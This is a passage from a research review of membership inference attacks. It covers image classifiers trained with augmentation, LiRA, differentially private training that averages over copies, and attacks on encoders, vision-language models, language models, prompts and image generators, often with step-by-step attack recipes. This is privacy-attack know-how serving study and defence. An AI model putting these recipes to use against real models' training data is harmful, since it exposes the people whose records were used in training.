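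MixupMMD was the strongest of the other defences tested. It trains the network on blends of two pictures and penalises it for answering differently on training pictures than on others. It lowered the best attack's accuracy to 72.2%, but the networks then classified only 50.8% of test pictures correctly. Adding crops and flips to MixupMMD lowered the attack's accuracy to 55.1%.

Those attacks did not query the model with augmented copies, so they could have missed the signal that Choquette-Choo and colleagues found. He, Li and colleagues therefore built an attack that uses them.

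1. The attacker trains a shadow model with the same architecture and augmentation as the target.
2. The attacker queries it on ten cropped and flipped copies of each picture and keeps the three highest confidences for each copy.
3. The attacker sorts the ten triples by their highest confidence and feeds the resulting 30 numbers to a small neural network, which learns to tell members from non-members.
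4. The attacker repeats the queries on the target and passes the numbers to the trained network.

Sorting removes the arbitrary order of the copies, which had defeated Yu and colleagues' network on raw losses.

Using altered copies raised the attack's accuracy from 63.6% to 67.8% on CIFAR-10 networks trained with crops and flips, but only from 56.0% to 56.9% on those trained with RandAugment. On CIFAR-100, the attack on the original picture was 97.5% accurate against networks trained without augmentation. Even with altered copies, the attack reached only 89.3% against networks trained with crops and flips and 71.0% against those trained with RandAugment.

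Without augmentation, the CIFAR-100 networks classified all their training pictures correctly but only 32.5% of test pictures, so almost any regularisation would have helped. The attacker queried only crops and flips, even when the developer had used RandAugment. An attacker who queried RandAugment copies might have gained more than 0.9 points. Still, the attacker who matched the developer's augmentation also did worse than against a network trained without augmentation.

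### Attacks with few false accusations

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, who are not the team behind DHAttack, argue that average accuracy has misled earlier studies of augmentation. They start from the memorisation score of an example, which is

P(correct answer | trained with the example) − P(correct answer | trained without it).

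If 95% of models trained with a picture classify it correctly and 30% of models trained without it do, its score is 0.65. High scores tend to belong to unusual pictures. Li and colleagues found that attacks that apply one rule to all pictures were less likely to identify a member the higher its score was, although members with high scores should be the easiest to detect. LiRA, which judges each picture against shadow models, did not have this problem, so they used it to test the effect of augmentation again.

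ResNet18 networks were trained on about 30,000 pictures each and attacked using 127 shadow models trained in the same way. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 20.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 54.3% on CIFAR-100 when the networks were trained without augmentation. When they were trained with crops and flips, it identified 8.2% and 34.2%. The attacker queried ten copies of each picture against the networks trained with crops and flips, and only the original against the others, because those choices worked better. Crops and flips therefore gave some protection even when the attacker knew about them and queried copies, but LiRA still identified about 2,500 training pictures per network on CIFAR-10.

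Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026) measured a much larger effect in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, also with LiRA, ResNet18 and 30,000 training pictures. They do not say which CIFAR collection they used, but the test accuracies suggest CIFAR-10. The table compares some of their results with the CIFAR-10 results of Li and colleagues.

| Experiment | Augmentation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
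|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahmani | none | 100% | 76.6% | 19.6% |
| Rahmani | cutout | 99.2% | 76.5% | 10.0% |
| Rahmani | mirror flips | 98.8% | 72.6% | 4.5% |
| Rahmani | crops | 95.8% | 84.3% | 0.73% |
| Rahmani | crops and mirror flips | 92.9% | 82.4% | 0.33% |
| Rahmani | all techniques combined | 94.9% | 89.2% | 0.18% |
| Li | none | 100% | 82.9% | 20.4% |
| Li | crops and mirror flips | 100% | 92.8% | 8.2% |

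The two experiments agree closely on networks trained without augmentation, but differ by a factor of about 25 on networks trained with crops and flips. This may be because Rahmani and colleagues' network learned its training set less completely, which left an attacker less to find. It got 7% of its own training pictures wrong and reached only 82.4% test accuracy, while Li and colleagues' augmented networks fitted every training picture and reached 92.8%. A developer who wants an accurate classifier would probably keep training and end up closer to Li and colleagues' 8.2% than to Rahmani and colleagues' 0.33%. The heavily regularised networks in the 2026 re-evaluation of LiRA were 94% accurate and leaked 2.8%, which suggests that a developer can do better than 8.2% without losing accuracy.

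In *When Does Data Augmentation Help With Membership Inference Attacks?*, Kaya and Dumitras (2021) had already connected strong augmentation with incomplete training. They tested seven augmentation methods and differential privacy on three image tasks, using two attacks. Augmentation applied to make the model more accurate did not reduce the risk of membership inference, and the methods that did reduce it lowered accuracy. They also compared how different methods change the ranking of the losses, and found that intense augmentation resembled training for less time. This gives one possible explanation for the lower accuracy, since a method that protects members by stopping the model from fitting them closely will often also stop it from learning something useful.

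Incomplete training does not fully explain the protection from augmentation, however. Rahmani and colleagues also attacked a network trained without augmentation at several points during training. At 93.6% training accuracy, its test accuracy was 72.3% and LiRA identified 4.6% of its members. Their network trained with crops and flips had about the same training accuracy, but its test accuracy was ten points higher and LiRA identified only 0.33% of its members. To reduce LiRA's success to the level of guessing by stopping early, they had to stop at a test accuracy of 67.4%. In this experiment, augmentation gave a much better trade-off between privacy and test accuracy than stopping early.

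Li and colleagues also found exceptions to the rule that protection lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-100, they added other methods to crops and flips. Giving wrong labels to a random share of the training pictures cut LiRA's TPR from 34.2% to 19.5%, but lowered test accuracy only from 70.3% to 69.9%. Distillation, which trains the target on another network's confidences instead of the original labels, cut the TPR to 28.7% and raised test accuracy to 72.6%. Extra noise, cutout and colour changes made almost no difference.

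### What the attacker knows, and what the gap predicts

Rahmani and colleagues tested whether an attacker benefits from knowing the developer's augmentation. When the target network was trained with CIFAR-Policy, a set of alterations designed for CIFAR pictures, using shadow models trained with the same alterations made the attack up to five times more successful. When the target was trained with all the techniques combined, matching shadow models made the attack worse than conventional ones did. The researchers suggest that combining several random alterations makes it hard to reproduce the altered pictures the target was trained on, and that augmentation hides how difficult each picture is, which the attacker needs to know.

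They conclude that an attacker gains nothing from knowing the target's complex training methods, but their evidence is weak because it comes from one combination of methods on one type of network. Carlini and colleagues found that the attack worked best when the attacker guessed the augmentation correctly, and there is no obvious reason why shadow models trained like the target would be a worse guide to it. The surprising result could come from how the attacker trained or used the shadow models. An auditor should try shadow models trained both with and without the target's methods, and report the stronger attack.

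The two groups also seem to disagree about whether the train–test gap predicts the leak. Rahmani and colleagues attacked more than 1,000 networks and found that the leak rose clearly with the gap, which predicted it better than test accuracy did. Li and colleagues found only a weak correlation on CIFAR-10 with LiRA (0.22, compared with 0.71 for an attack that thresholds the highest confidence). But the gap hardly varied across the eight kinds of augmented training they compared, with averages between 6.7 and 7.4 points. When they removed crops and flips, the gap grew to 17 points and the leak more than doubled. Small changes in the gap are therefore a much weaker guide to the risk than large ones. Even among Rahmani and colleagues' networks, models with the same gap could differ tenfold in how many members LiRA caught.

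### Alterations that make the leak worse

Augmentation covers methods that change the picture, the label or both, and some of them increase the risk of membership inference. Label smoothing changes only the label. For a picture of a cat, the developer might train the model to give 82% confidence to "cat" and 2% to each of nine other classes, instead of 100% to "cat". Label smoothing often raises test accuracy, but Kaya and Dumitras found that it consistently increased this risk.

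He, Li and colleagues also found that label smoothing makes members easier to identify, and they attribute this to the confidence the model gives the wrong classes. Training with smoothing teaches the model to spread its remaining confidence evenly over those classes for members. On a non-member, the model is more likely to give some wrong classes much more confidence than others, such as 10% for "dog" and almost nothing for "lorry". An attacker who sees every confidence can look for the even spread. On CIFAR-100, smoothing raised the best attack's accuracy from 97.6% to 98.8%.

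Li and colleagues found a less consistent effect with LiRA. Adding label smoothing to crops and flips raised the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 34.2% to 39.2% on CIFAR-100, and from 5.3% to 7.9% on a collection of house-number photographs. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the TPR from 8.2% to 5.2%. They conclude that smoothing does not always make models leak more. But LiRA, as they ran it, uses only the model's confidence in the correct class, so their CIFAR-10 result does not rule out a leak through how evenly the model spreads its remaining confidence over the other classes.

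Mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels, slightly reduced membership leakage on CIFAR-100 when added to crops and flips. But used alone, it raised the attack's TPR from 54.3% to 75.9%, and test accuracy fell from 54.0% to 49.3%.

Adversarial training had the largest effect. The developer makes adversarial examples from the training pictures and trains on them with the correct labels. This resembles the situation Choquette-Choo and colleagues set up, because the network has to fit the whole neighbourhood of every member. With the standard method, LiRA's TPR rose from 8.2% to 23.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.2% to 68.6% on CIFAR-100, while test accuracy fell by 11 and 19 points respectively. Li and colleagues explain that fitting all these altered pictures is harder, which increases each picture's influence on the network, and that the network memorises many pictures it would not otherwise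 have needed to. A variant that also flattens the loss around the network's weights leaked much less, with a TPR of 10.6% on CIFAR-10, and resisted small malicious changes better.

The number of different copies probably also matters. The crops and flips in Li and colleagues' training allow 162 versions of a picture, as in Carlini and colleagues' experiments, so over 100 passes each version is used 0.6 times on average. Choquette-Choo and colleagues used the same few shifts in every pass, and Yu and colleagues trained on three to ten copies per picture. A network can fit a few repeated copies almost as closely as an original, which gives an attacker who knows those copies something precise to test. It has less chance to fit copies this closely when nearly all of them are new. This would explain why the evidence for exposure comes mainly from experiments with few copies, and it fits Yu and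 colleagues' finding that attacks weakened as k grew.

### Differential privacy for an example and all its copies

Differential privacy limits every attack, including ones that nobody has tried yet, but the developer has to count the copies correctly. A training algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one example, and for any set S of possible trained models,

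P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ.

A small ε means that the example has little effect on which model training produces. The δ allows for rare exceptions, and developers usually set it below one divided by the number of training examples. The guarantee covers everything that anyone computes from the model, so it holds however many copies the attacker queries.

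The definition depends on what counts as one example. Suppose a developer makes 16 copies of each photograph, saves them as separate training examples and runs a private algorithm with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0. The guarantee then covers each copy on its own. Removing one photograph means removing 16 examples, and each removal can change the probabilities by a factor of up to e^0.5. Together they can change the probabilities by a factor of up to e^8, so the guarantee for the whole photograph is only ε = 8. Researchers call this rule group privacy. *DP-Mix* (2023) also warns that making k copies of each example before private training compromises the guarantee.

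Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the definition to an example together with all its copies. With δ = 0, a guarantee for the whole group means that the ratio A/B in their first theorem, which compares training with and without the example's copies, is at most e^ε. Putting this into the theorem gives

P(member | θ, copies) ≤ σ( ε + log(p/(1 − p)) ),

where p is again the share of members among the examples tested. The bound does not contain k, because ε already limits the combined influence of all the copies.

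If 10% of the candidates are members, no attacker who uses the model can be more than 23% sure that a particular candidate is one when ε = 1. When ε = 8, the limit rises to 99.7%, which gives almost no protection. This bound is tighter than the one from Yeom and colleagues, which stops constraining the attacker before ε reaches 1.

### Private training that averages over copies

Developers usually get such a guarantee for neural networks from differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, they compute the gradient for each example in a batch, which is the direction in which that example would push the parameters. They shrink any gradient longer than a set length C to that length, add up the gradients, and add random noise in proportion to C. The noise can hide any single example's contribution because no example contributes more than C.

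De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, looked for a way to combine differentially private training with augmentation. The usual practice of drawing one randomly altered copy of each picture lowered both training and validation accuracy. They think it makes the gradients more variable, so training needs more steps, and each step uses up some of the privacy budget. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) reports the same consistent loss of accuracy.

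Using several copies and shrinking each copy's gradient separately is no solution. If C is 1 and a picture has 16 copies, their gradients could together contribute up to 16, so the noise would no longer hide the picture as well. De and colleagues change the order of operations instead:

1. For each picture in the batch, make k random copies and compute the gradient for each.
2. Average the k gradients.
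3. Shrink the average to length C if it is longer.
4. Add the results for all the pictures, add noise in proportion to C, and update the parameters.

A picture now contributes at most C, no matter how many copies it has. The copies therefore don't weaken the privacy guarantee, which covers the picture and its copies together, as in Yu and colleagues' bound.

With ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, averaging over 16 copies raised validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.2% to 78.4%. Training accuracy rose from 74.7% to 79.4%, so the gap narrowed from 3.5 points to one. In a separate test with a smaller network, accuracy kept improving as the number of copies rose from two to 32. The best network, with 32 copies and larger batches, reached 81.4% on the official test set, compared with a previous record of 71.7% at about the same ε. The same type of network exceeds 95% without privacy, so the guarantee still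 lowered accuracy by more than 13 points. A year before these 2022 results, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that their private networks matched undefended ones only at ε above 100, where the guarantee means almost nothing.

Averaging over copies trades some of the privacy loss for more computation, because the developer has to compute a gradient for every copy at every step. The 2023 follow-up describes the increase in computation as substantial. The benefit may also depend on the type of network. *TAN Without a Burn* (2022) found that averaging over copies mattered more for a vision transformer trained privately on ImageNet than for the convolutional networks that De and colleagues used.

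Pretraining on public images reduces the loss of accuracy much further. De and colleagues pretrained a network on ImageNet and then trained it privately on CIFAR-10, reaching 94.7% accuracy at ε = 1 and 96.7% at ε = 8. The privacy guarantee covers the CIFAR-10 images but not the ImageNet images. The researchers chose their training settings by repeated trials on the same data, and their ε does not include the privacy loss from those trials.

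*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, a 2023 paper, tested whether averaging over copies leaks more in practice than the calculation allows. The audit attacks the training algorithm and uses the success rate to calculate the smallest ε consistent with it. If the copies caused an additional leak, this ε should rise with the number of copies, k, but on CIFAR-10 it showed no clear trend. De and colleagues also ran membership inference attacks on their own training code, and the leak they measured stayed within the theoretical limits at every ε they tried.

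## Image encoders, language models and image generators

The attacks described so far check a classifier's answers against the correct class, but many models' outputs have no correct class. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, a language model continues a text, and an image generator draws a picture from a description. An attacker can still query these models with altered copies of an example, but must measure something else, and the best measure depends on what the model was trained to do.

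### Encoders that learn from pairs of copies

Contrastive learning trains an image encoder without labels. The developer makes two augmented copies of each picture and trains the encoder to give both copies similar lists of numbers, known as feature vectors, while giving copies of different pictures dissimilar ones. In SimCLR, a popular version of the method, the loss for copy i with partner j is

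loss = −log( e^(s_ij/T) / sum over all other copies m of e^(s_im/T) ),

where s is the cosine similarity of two vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) and T is a constant that the developer chooses. Suppose T is 0.5 and the batch contains two pictures, so that copy i has one partner and two unrelated copies, each with a similarity of 0.1. Raising the partner's similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss from 0.64 to 0.34.

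For classifiers, Yu and colleagues' theorem did not support attacks that treat steady answers as a sign of membership. The loss used to train these image encoders, however, is lower when copies of the same picture get similar vectors, so an overfitted encoder should give more similar vectors to copies of its training pictures than to copies of other pictures. *EncoderMI* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference to infer membership.

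1. The attacker makes ten augmented copies of a picture and gets a feature vector for each from the target encoder.
2. The attacker computes the cosine similarity of every pair. Ten copies form 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs.
3. The attacker trains a shadow encoder on 10,000 other pictures, keeps 10,000 more as non-members, and computes the same 45 similarities for all of them.
4. The attacker uses these to set a threshold on the average similarity, or to train a small neural network on the 45 values sorted from highest to lowest.

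Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity s have a squared distance of 2 − 2s. An average similarity of 0.95 therefore means an average squared distance of 0.1, so a threshold on the average similarity is also a threshold on how widely the vectors scatter.

Liu and colleagues trained each target encoder on 10,000 pictures for 1,600 passes. On CIFAR-10, the attack reached a balanced accuracy of 91.4% using the sorted list of similarities and 86.6% using their average. These results assume that the attacker knew the kind of data, the architecture and the training method. An attacker who guessed all three wrongly still reached 86.2% with the sorted list. A third version, which used a network that ignores the order of the similarities, did worse than both, probably because such networks are harder to train.

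Attacks designed for classifiers hardly worked. Feeding the feature vector to a membership classifier as if it were a list of confidences gave 50.7%, because a single vector does not show how well the encoder has fitted the picture. Liu and colleagues also built an image classifier on top of the encoder and ran the attack of Choquette-Choo and colleagues on it with ten altered copies, which gave 54.6%.

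On CIFAR-10, the best attack caught 93.5% of members, but its balanced accuracy implies that it also flagged about 11% of non-members. If 1% of the candidates were members, only about 8% of the examples it flagged would be members. The attack also became more accurate as the training set shrank, and 10,000 pictures is a very small training set for an encoder.

Developers can't easily avoid the leak by dropping augmentation, because contrastive learning depends on it. Liu and colleagues started with an encoder trained only on blurred copies, then added the four alterations the attacker used, one at a time. Each addition helped the attack but also made the encoder more useful for classification. Stopping training early involved the same trade-off.

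Liu and colleagues also attacked CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with captions. CLIP learns to match each altered picture with its caption, so two altered copies of one picture should both end up near the caption's vector, and therefore near each other. OpenAI has not released the training set, so they collected 1,000 pictures from Google image search as likely members, and made 1,000 certain non-members by joining pairs of pictures side by side. They repeated this with pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. The attack's accuracy was between 66% and 75%.

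This is weak evidence that the attack can detect CLIP's training data. One random crop of a joined picture may show mostly the left half and another mostly the right, so any encoder would give the crops dissimilar vectors, even one trained on the joined picture. A fairer test would have used ordinary photographs as non-members.

### Blurred pictures and vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. LLaVA-1.5, for example, passes a picture through CLIP's encoder and a small connecting network, then gives the result to a language model. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, adapted EncoderMI to such models. In designing their attack, ICIMIA, they assumed that a model can still recognise a picture it has memorised when some of the detail is gone.

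The attacker blurs the picture slightly and passes both versions through the encoder and the connecting network. These produce one vector for each small patch of the picture. The score is

score = (1/N) × sum over the N patches of cos(e_i, e_i′),

where e_i is the vector for patch i of the original and e_i′ is the vector for the same patch of the blurred version. A high score suggests membership. This needs access to the model's internals, which an attacker has only if the developer has released them.

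An attacker without that access can ask the model for a concise description of each version and then measure how similar the two descriptions are. This attack needs a much stronger blur, probably because a slight change to the picture barely changes the description.

Wu and colleagues tested both versions on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The table compares the two versions with MaxRényi, the best of six earlier methods, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next word.

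| Attack | What the attacker reads | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICIMIA, blurred picture | Vectors from the encoder and connecting network | 0.881 | 33.3% |
| ICIMIA, blurred picture | Vectors from the encoder alone | 0.885 | 41.3% |
| MaxRényi | Probabilities of each next word | 0.743 | 12.7% |
| ICIMIA, blurred picture | The two descriptions | 0.652 | 13.7% |

ICIMIA and MaxRényi aren't directly comparable, because the attacker reads different outputs in each case. The second row raises a bigger problem. LLaVA's developers kept the encoder frozen while training the rest of the model, so the encoder's vectors cannot contain any trace of LLaVA's training. Yet the encoder alone did slightly better than the encoder and connecting network together. Wu and colleagues suggest that the pictures may have been in CLIP's own training data, and call for new benchmarks that define the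 problem better.

The results can't separate the effect of membership from other differences between the test pictures. The pictures come from a benchmark that Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) built to test membership inference, in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*. The members are photographs from MS COCO, an older research collection that drew on Flickr, and the non-members are photographs uploaded to Flickr from January 2024 onwards. Photographs taken years apart may differ in camera, compression and subject, and any of these could affect how much a blur changes the vectors.

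ICIMIA also fails on the same benchmark's other picture set, whose non-members are pictures that the image generator DALL-E 2 made from captions of the members. Wu and colleagues found that many AI-made pictures withstand blurring better than the photographs they imitate, whether or not those photographs were members. The score therefore depends on the kind of picture tested, and ICIMIA does not adjust for this. A label-only attack such as OSLO handles the equivalent problem by estimating how much change each image should withstand.

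Li and colleagues also supply two artificial collections that avoid the problem, one of random grids of coloured shapes and the other of random grids of letters and digits. A researcher fine-tunes a model on a random half of either collection and uses the other half as non-members, so the two groups differ only by chance.

### When an attack detects the source

Researchers who study large models often can't make such a split, because they don't control the training data and may not know what it is. They usually pick members from a source the developer probably used, then look for non-members that resemble them. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested eight benchmarks made this way. For each one they wrote a "blind" attack, which guesses membership from the example alone, without querying the target model. Every blind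 attack beat the best published result on its benchmark.

The table shows six of them. Each row uses the measure that earlier work reported.

| Benchmark | Measure | Best attack on the model | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia pages on events) | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (extracts from books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
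| arXiv papers, neighbouring months | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Gutenberg (books) | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (pictures with captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |

In WikiMIA, the members are pages about events from before 2017 and the non-members are pages from after January 2023. Labeling a text a member if it mentions no date from 2023 or later caught 52.3% of members at an FPR of 5%. The 94.7% came from a simple classifier that uses only which words a text contains. Das and colleagues trained it on 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest.

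Narrowing the gap in dates between members and non-members helps but may not be enough. In the benchmark that compares arXiv papers from February and March 2023, the March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or a term from the template for a conference with a deadline that month. Clues that pointed to February were weaker, but a few rare words still identified 2.7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

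Despite these results, the published attacks could have detected a real trace of training as well as differences between the sources, such as dates. But a benchmark can't show how much of an attack's success comes from the model if a blind attack does better on it.

Das and colleagues recommend dealing with this by testing on models whose training data has a clear random split, such as those trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. Another way is to measure the effect of the source and subtract it. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this for models that make predictions from tables, by running the same test with the same membership labels on a second model trained on entirely different data. If a test were 70% accurate on the target and 65% on the second model, only the extra five points would be evidence that the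 examples were in the target's training data.

### Reworded texts as a control group

Attacks on language models must alter text, which is harder than altering images. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) points out that text has no equivalent of a small change to every pixel, and that the size of language models makes it hard to search for the smallest change that alters an answer. Attackers therefore usually replace words.

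In *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, the attacker compares the loss on a text with the average loss on k reworded versions:

score = ℓ(x) − (1/k) × sum over the k versions of ℓ(x_i).

The loss of a text measures how poorly the model predicts each next word. Suppose a sentence has a loss of 2.1 and its reworded versions average 2.6. The score is the difference, −0.5, which suggests that the model has memorized this exact wording. A common phrase might have a loss of 1.2 and reworded versions that also average 1.2, so its score is zero even though its loss is much lower.

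In the attacks on image classifiers, a low loss on the copies was evidence of membership, but here it is evidence against it, because the attacker makes different assumptions about training. An image classifier's developer often trains on altered copies, whereas a language model's developer has probably never used these particular rewordings. The attacker can therefore use the copies for per-example calibration, as other attacks use shadow models.

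The reworded versions must be as predictable as the original. The neighbourhood attack therefore replaces one word at a time rather than paraphrasing, which changes the structure of a sentence and so its loss. It finds replacements with BERT, a model that predicts missing words from their context. If the attacker hid the last word of "The movie was great", BERT might suggest "bad". To prevent this, the attacker leaves the word in place and randomly blanks out 70% of the numbers that represent it, so that BERT still has some information about its meaning.

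The target was a small version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on 60,000 news summaries, 150,000 tweets or 100,000 Wikipedia extracts. In each case, the non-members were an equal number of texts from the same collection, which rules out most of the problems with dates and sources. The table compares the attack with a threshold on the loss and with reference models, also called shadow models.

| Attack | AUC, news | AUC, tweets | AUC, Wikipedia | TPR at 1% FPR, news |
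|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 3.5% |
| Neighbourhood | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 8.3% |
| Reference model, similar data | 0.78 | 0.81 | – | 4.9% |
| Reference model, same collection | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 18.9% |

The neighbourhood attack clearly beat the loss threshold and needed no data of the attacker's own. A reference model trained on texts from the same collection did much better, but one trained on similar texts was no better overall. Reworded copies are therefore most useful to an attacker who can't get data that closely matches the target's training data.

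This attack needs far more altered copies than attacks on images, where most of the gain came from the second query. On the news summaries, five copies of each text gave a TPR of 3.0% at an FPR of 1%, 25 gave 6.7% and 100 gave 8.3%. Replacing two words in each copy instead of one cut the TPR from 8.3% to 4.1%, presumably because the copies became less comparable with the original. Training GPT-2 with differential privacy at ε = 10 cut the TPR to 1.5%.

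The neighbourhood attack does less well on text from a model's original training data. Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *AttenMIA*, tested it on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, where its AUC averaged 0.65 over seven kinds of text. A plain measure of how well the model predicts the text did better, at 0.69 to 0.70. Three other attacks based on reworded text, labelled WS, RS and BT (apparently word substitution, random swaps and back-translation), averaged between 0.53 and 0.55.

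### Reading attention instead of the output

AttenMIA is itself an attack on language models, and it needs access to the model's internals. A language model contains many attention heads. For each word, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the words it draws on. The attacker alters the text in three ways, by deleting some words, replacing some with unrelated words, and putting an unrelated text in front. The attacker then measures how much each head's weights change:

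shift = average over the words i of the sum over j of A_ij × log(A_ij / A′_ij),

where A_ij is the weight that the head gives word j when processing word i, and A′_ij is the weight after the alteration. If a word's weights change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its contribution is about 0.09. The attacker collects the shifts from every head, then trains a small neural network on texts whose membership is known.

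On the 32-word-piece version of WikiMIA, these shifts gave AUCs between 0.978 and 0.997 on five models. But a list of words was enough to catch 94.7% of members on WikiMIA. AttenMIA's network could also rely on wording, because Zaree and colleagues train it on four fifths of the labelled members and non-members and test it on the rest. A model's attention depends on the words in the text, so the network could learn to recognise texts from 2023 without detecting any memorisation.

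MIMIR, a benchmark that draws both members and non-members from the Pile, is a better test. The table gives AUCs against the same 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. RECALL is an earlier attack that puts an unrelated text in front of the candidate and measures how much less likely the model then finds the candidate.

| Attack | WikiMIA (32 word pieces) | MIMIR, Wikipedia texts |
|---|---|---|
| RECALL | 0.916 | 0.54 |
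| AttenMIA, altered texts | 0.982 | 0.73 |

RECALL falls almost to chance when the two groups no longer come from different years. AttenMIA also falls on these texts but remains well above the other attacks, none of which exceeded 0.64. AttenMIA averaged 0.87 for this model over all seven kinds of text in MIMIR, compared with 0.70 for the best alternative, and was close to 1 on computer code and mathematics problems.

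These results are more convincing than those on WikiMIA, but it is unclear what the network detects. Zaree and colleagues write in one place that members' attention shifts more under alteration, because altering a member turns it into a non-member, and in another that it shifts less. The network works either way, since it learns which way the difference goes from labelled examples. The attack also did just as well on Pythia models trained on data with duplicate texts removed, although earlier work suggests that removing duplicates should reduce memorisation. Zaree and colleagues conclude that removing duplicates isn't enough to protect training data, but the network may partly detect something other than memorisation. Running it on the attention of a model trained on neither the members nor the non-members would help to settle the question.

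Attacks that use shadow models give firmer evidence about language models. LiRA remains the gold standard for confident accusations, according to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), though its need for hundreds of shadow models limits how well it scales. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) tests whether simpler attacks on language models fail because they lack shadow models or because the task is inherently hard. For each experiment, the researchers drew a fixed set of texts from C4, a large collection of web pages, and trained every shadow model on a random half of it, so a difference in source between training texts and other texts can't explain the results. They found that strong attacks can succeed on pre-trained language models, so at least some of the weakness of the simpler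 attacks comes from not calibrating with shadow models.

### Examples placed in a prompt

A user can also put labelled examples in a model's prompt and ask it to label a new one. The examples don't change the model's parameters, but they can still leak through its answers. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) studied this in *TabPATE* with TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. For example, a hospital might put several hundred patient records in the prompt. A record is then a member if it is in the prompt.

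For an attacker who sees only labels, they adapted the noise attack on classifiers. The attacker adds random noise to the record x, scaled to how much each column normally varies, and computes

s(x) = (1/k) × (number of the k noisy copies that get the same label as x).

If the model gives 47 of 50 noisy copies the same label as the original record, the score is 0.94. The attack on classifiers counts correct labels instead. This attack doesn't require the correct label, but a record also scores close to 1 if the model consistently gives it the same wrong label.

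Wahdany and colleagues calibrate the score for each record as LiRA does, using 128 shadow prompts, half of which include the record. This takes much less compute than usual because the attacker changes only the prompt and trains no models. Even with this calibration, the label score had an average AUC of only 0.55 over five datasets, and a TPR of 1.4% at an FPR of 1%. LiRA, using the model's confidence on a single query, reached 0.73 and 9.9%.

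Changing the amount of noise or the number of copies hardly helped. On a dataset of German credit records, the AUC stayed between 0.52 and 0.55. One record among hundreds probably moves the decision boundary too little to show up in a count of labels, while a confidence score can reflect small changes.

Without seeing scores, an attacker who can add examples to the prompt does far better. The attacker inserts copies of the record with a wrong label and counts how many it takes to change the model's answer. It takes more copies if the record is already in the prompt with its correct label. This attack had an AUC of 0.81 and a TPR of 29.7% at an FPR of 1%. It differs from using altered copies as queries because the attacker changes the label and puts the copies into the prompt.

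Wahdany and colleagues propose a defence called TabPATE, which divides the private records among several prompts, has the model label artificial records with each prompt, and combines the answers in a noisy vote. Users get a prompt that contains only the artificial records and their labels. In a test on the credit data, TabPATE reduced LiRA's success almost to chance. Average balanced accuracy on the prediction task fell from 76.7% to 71.2% at ε = 10, and to 55.6% at ε = 1.

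### Image generators and altered prompts

The usual attack on an image generator adds noise to a picture and measures how well the model restores it. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* that this reveals little about whether a picture was in the original training data. Generators such as Stable Diffusion first compress a picture, which removes most small alterations, and then add random noise, which hides the rest. The text prompt goes through neither step, so a change in its wording still affects the result.

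The SD-MIA attack alters the picture's caption instead. Slightly different captions should lead to the same image if the generator has memorised the picture, and to more varied images if it has not trained on it. The attacker only needs to be able to send prompts and see the generated images.

1. The attacker takes the picture's caption, or has a captioning model write one.
2. A language model rewrites it at three levels. A token-level change rephrases it, so that "a cat on a chair" becomes "a cat sitting on a chair". A style-level change adds a style, such as "photorealistic". A semantic-level change replaces the subject, for example with a dog on a sofa.
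3. The attacker sends each version to the generator ten times.
4. The attacker scores how closely each result resembles the original picture, comparing both the images and automatic captions of them, and averages only the highest scores at each level.
5. The attacker subtracts the score for the unaltered caption. A result near zero suggests a member, and a large drop suggests a non-member.

Using the highest scores reduces the effect of chance, because a generator that has memorised a picture should reproduce it at least occasionally. For example, a member's score might drop from 1.50 with its own caption to 1.47 with the altered ones, while a non-member's drops from 1.30 to 1.15.

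On four versions of Stable Diffusion, SD-MIA had AUCs of 0.66 to 0.67 and detected 14% to 18% of members at an FPR of 5%. The best earlier attack on each version had an AUC of 0.60 or 0.61. Qi and colleagues also ran the attack with one level of change at a time. Each level helped, and the token-level changes, the smallest, did well by themselves on some models, but combining all three levels gave the best results. The attack worked only slightly better with the original caption than with an automatic one, so a photographer who doesn't know what caption the developer used would lose little accuracy.

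The three older versions were tested on LAION-MI, whose non-members have captions machine-translated into English. Das and colleagues could identify some members of this benchmark from a few rare words and stray foreign characters in the captions. SD-MIA alters captions, so it may be sensitive to such differences.

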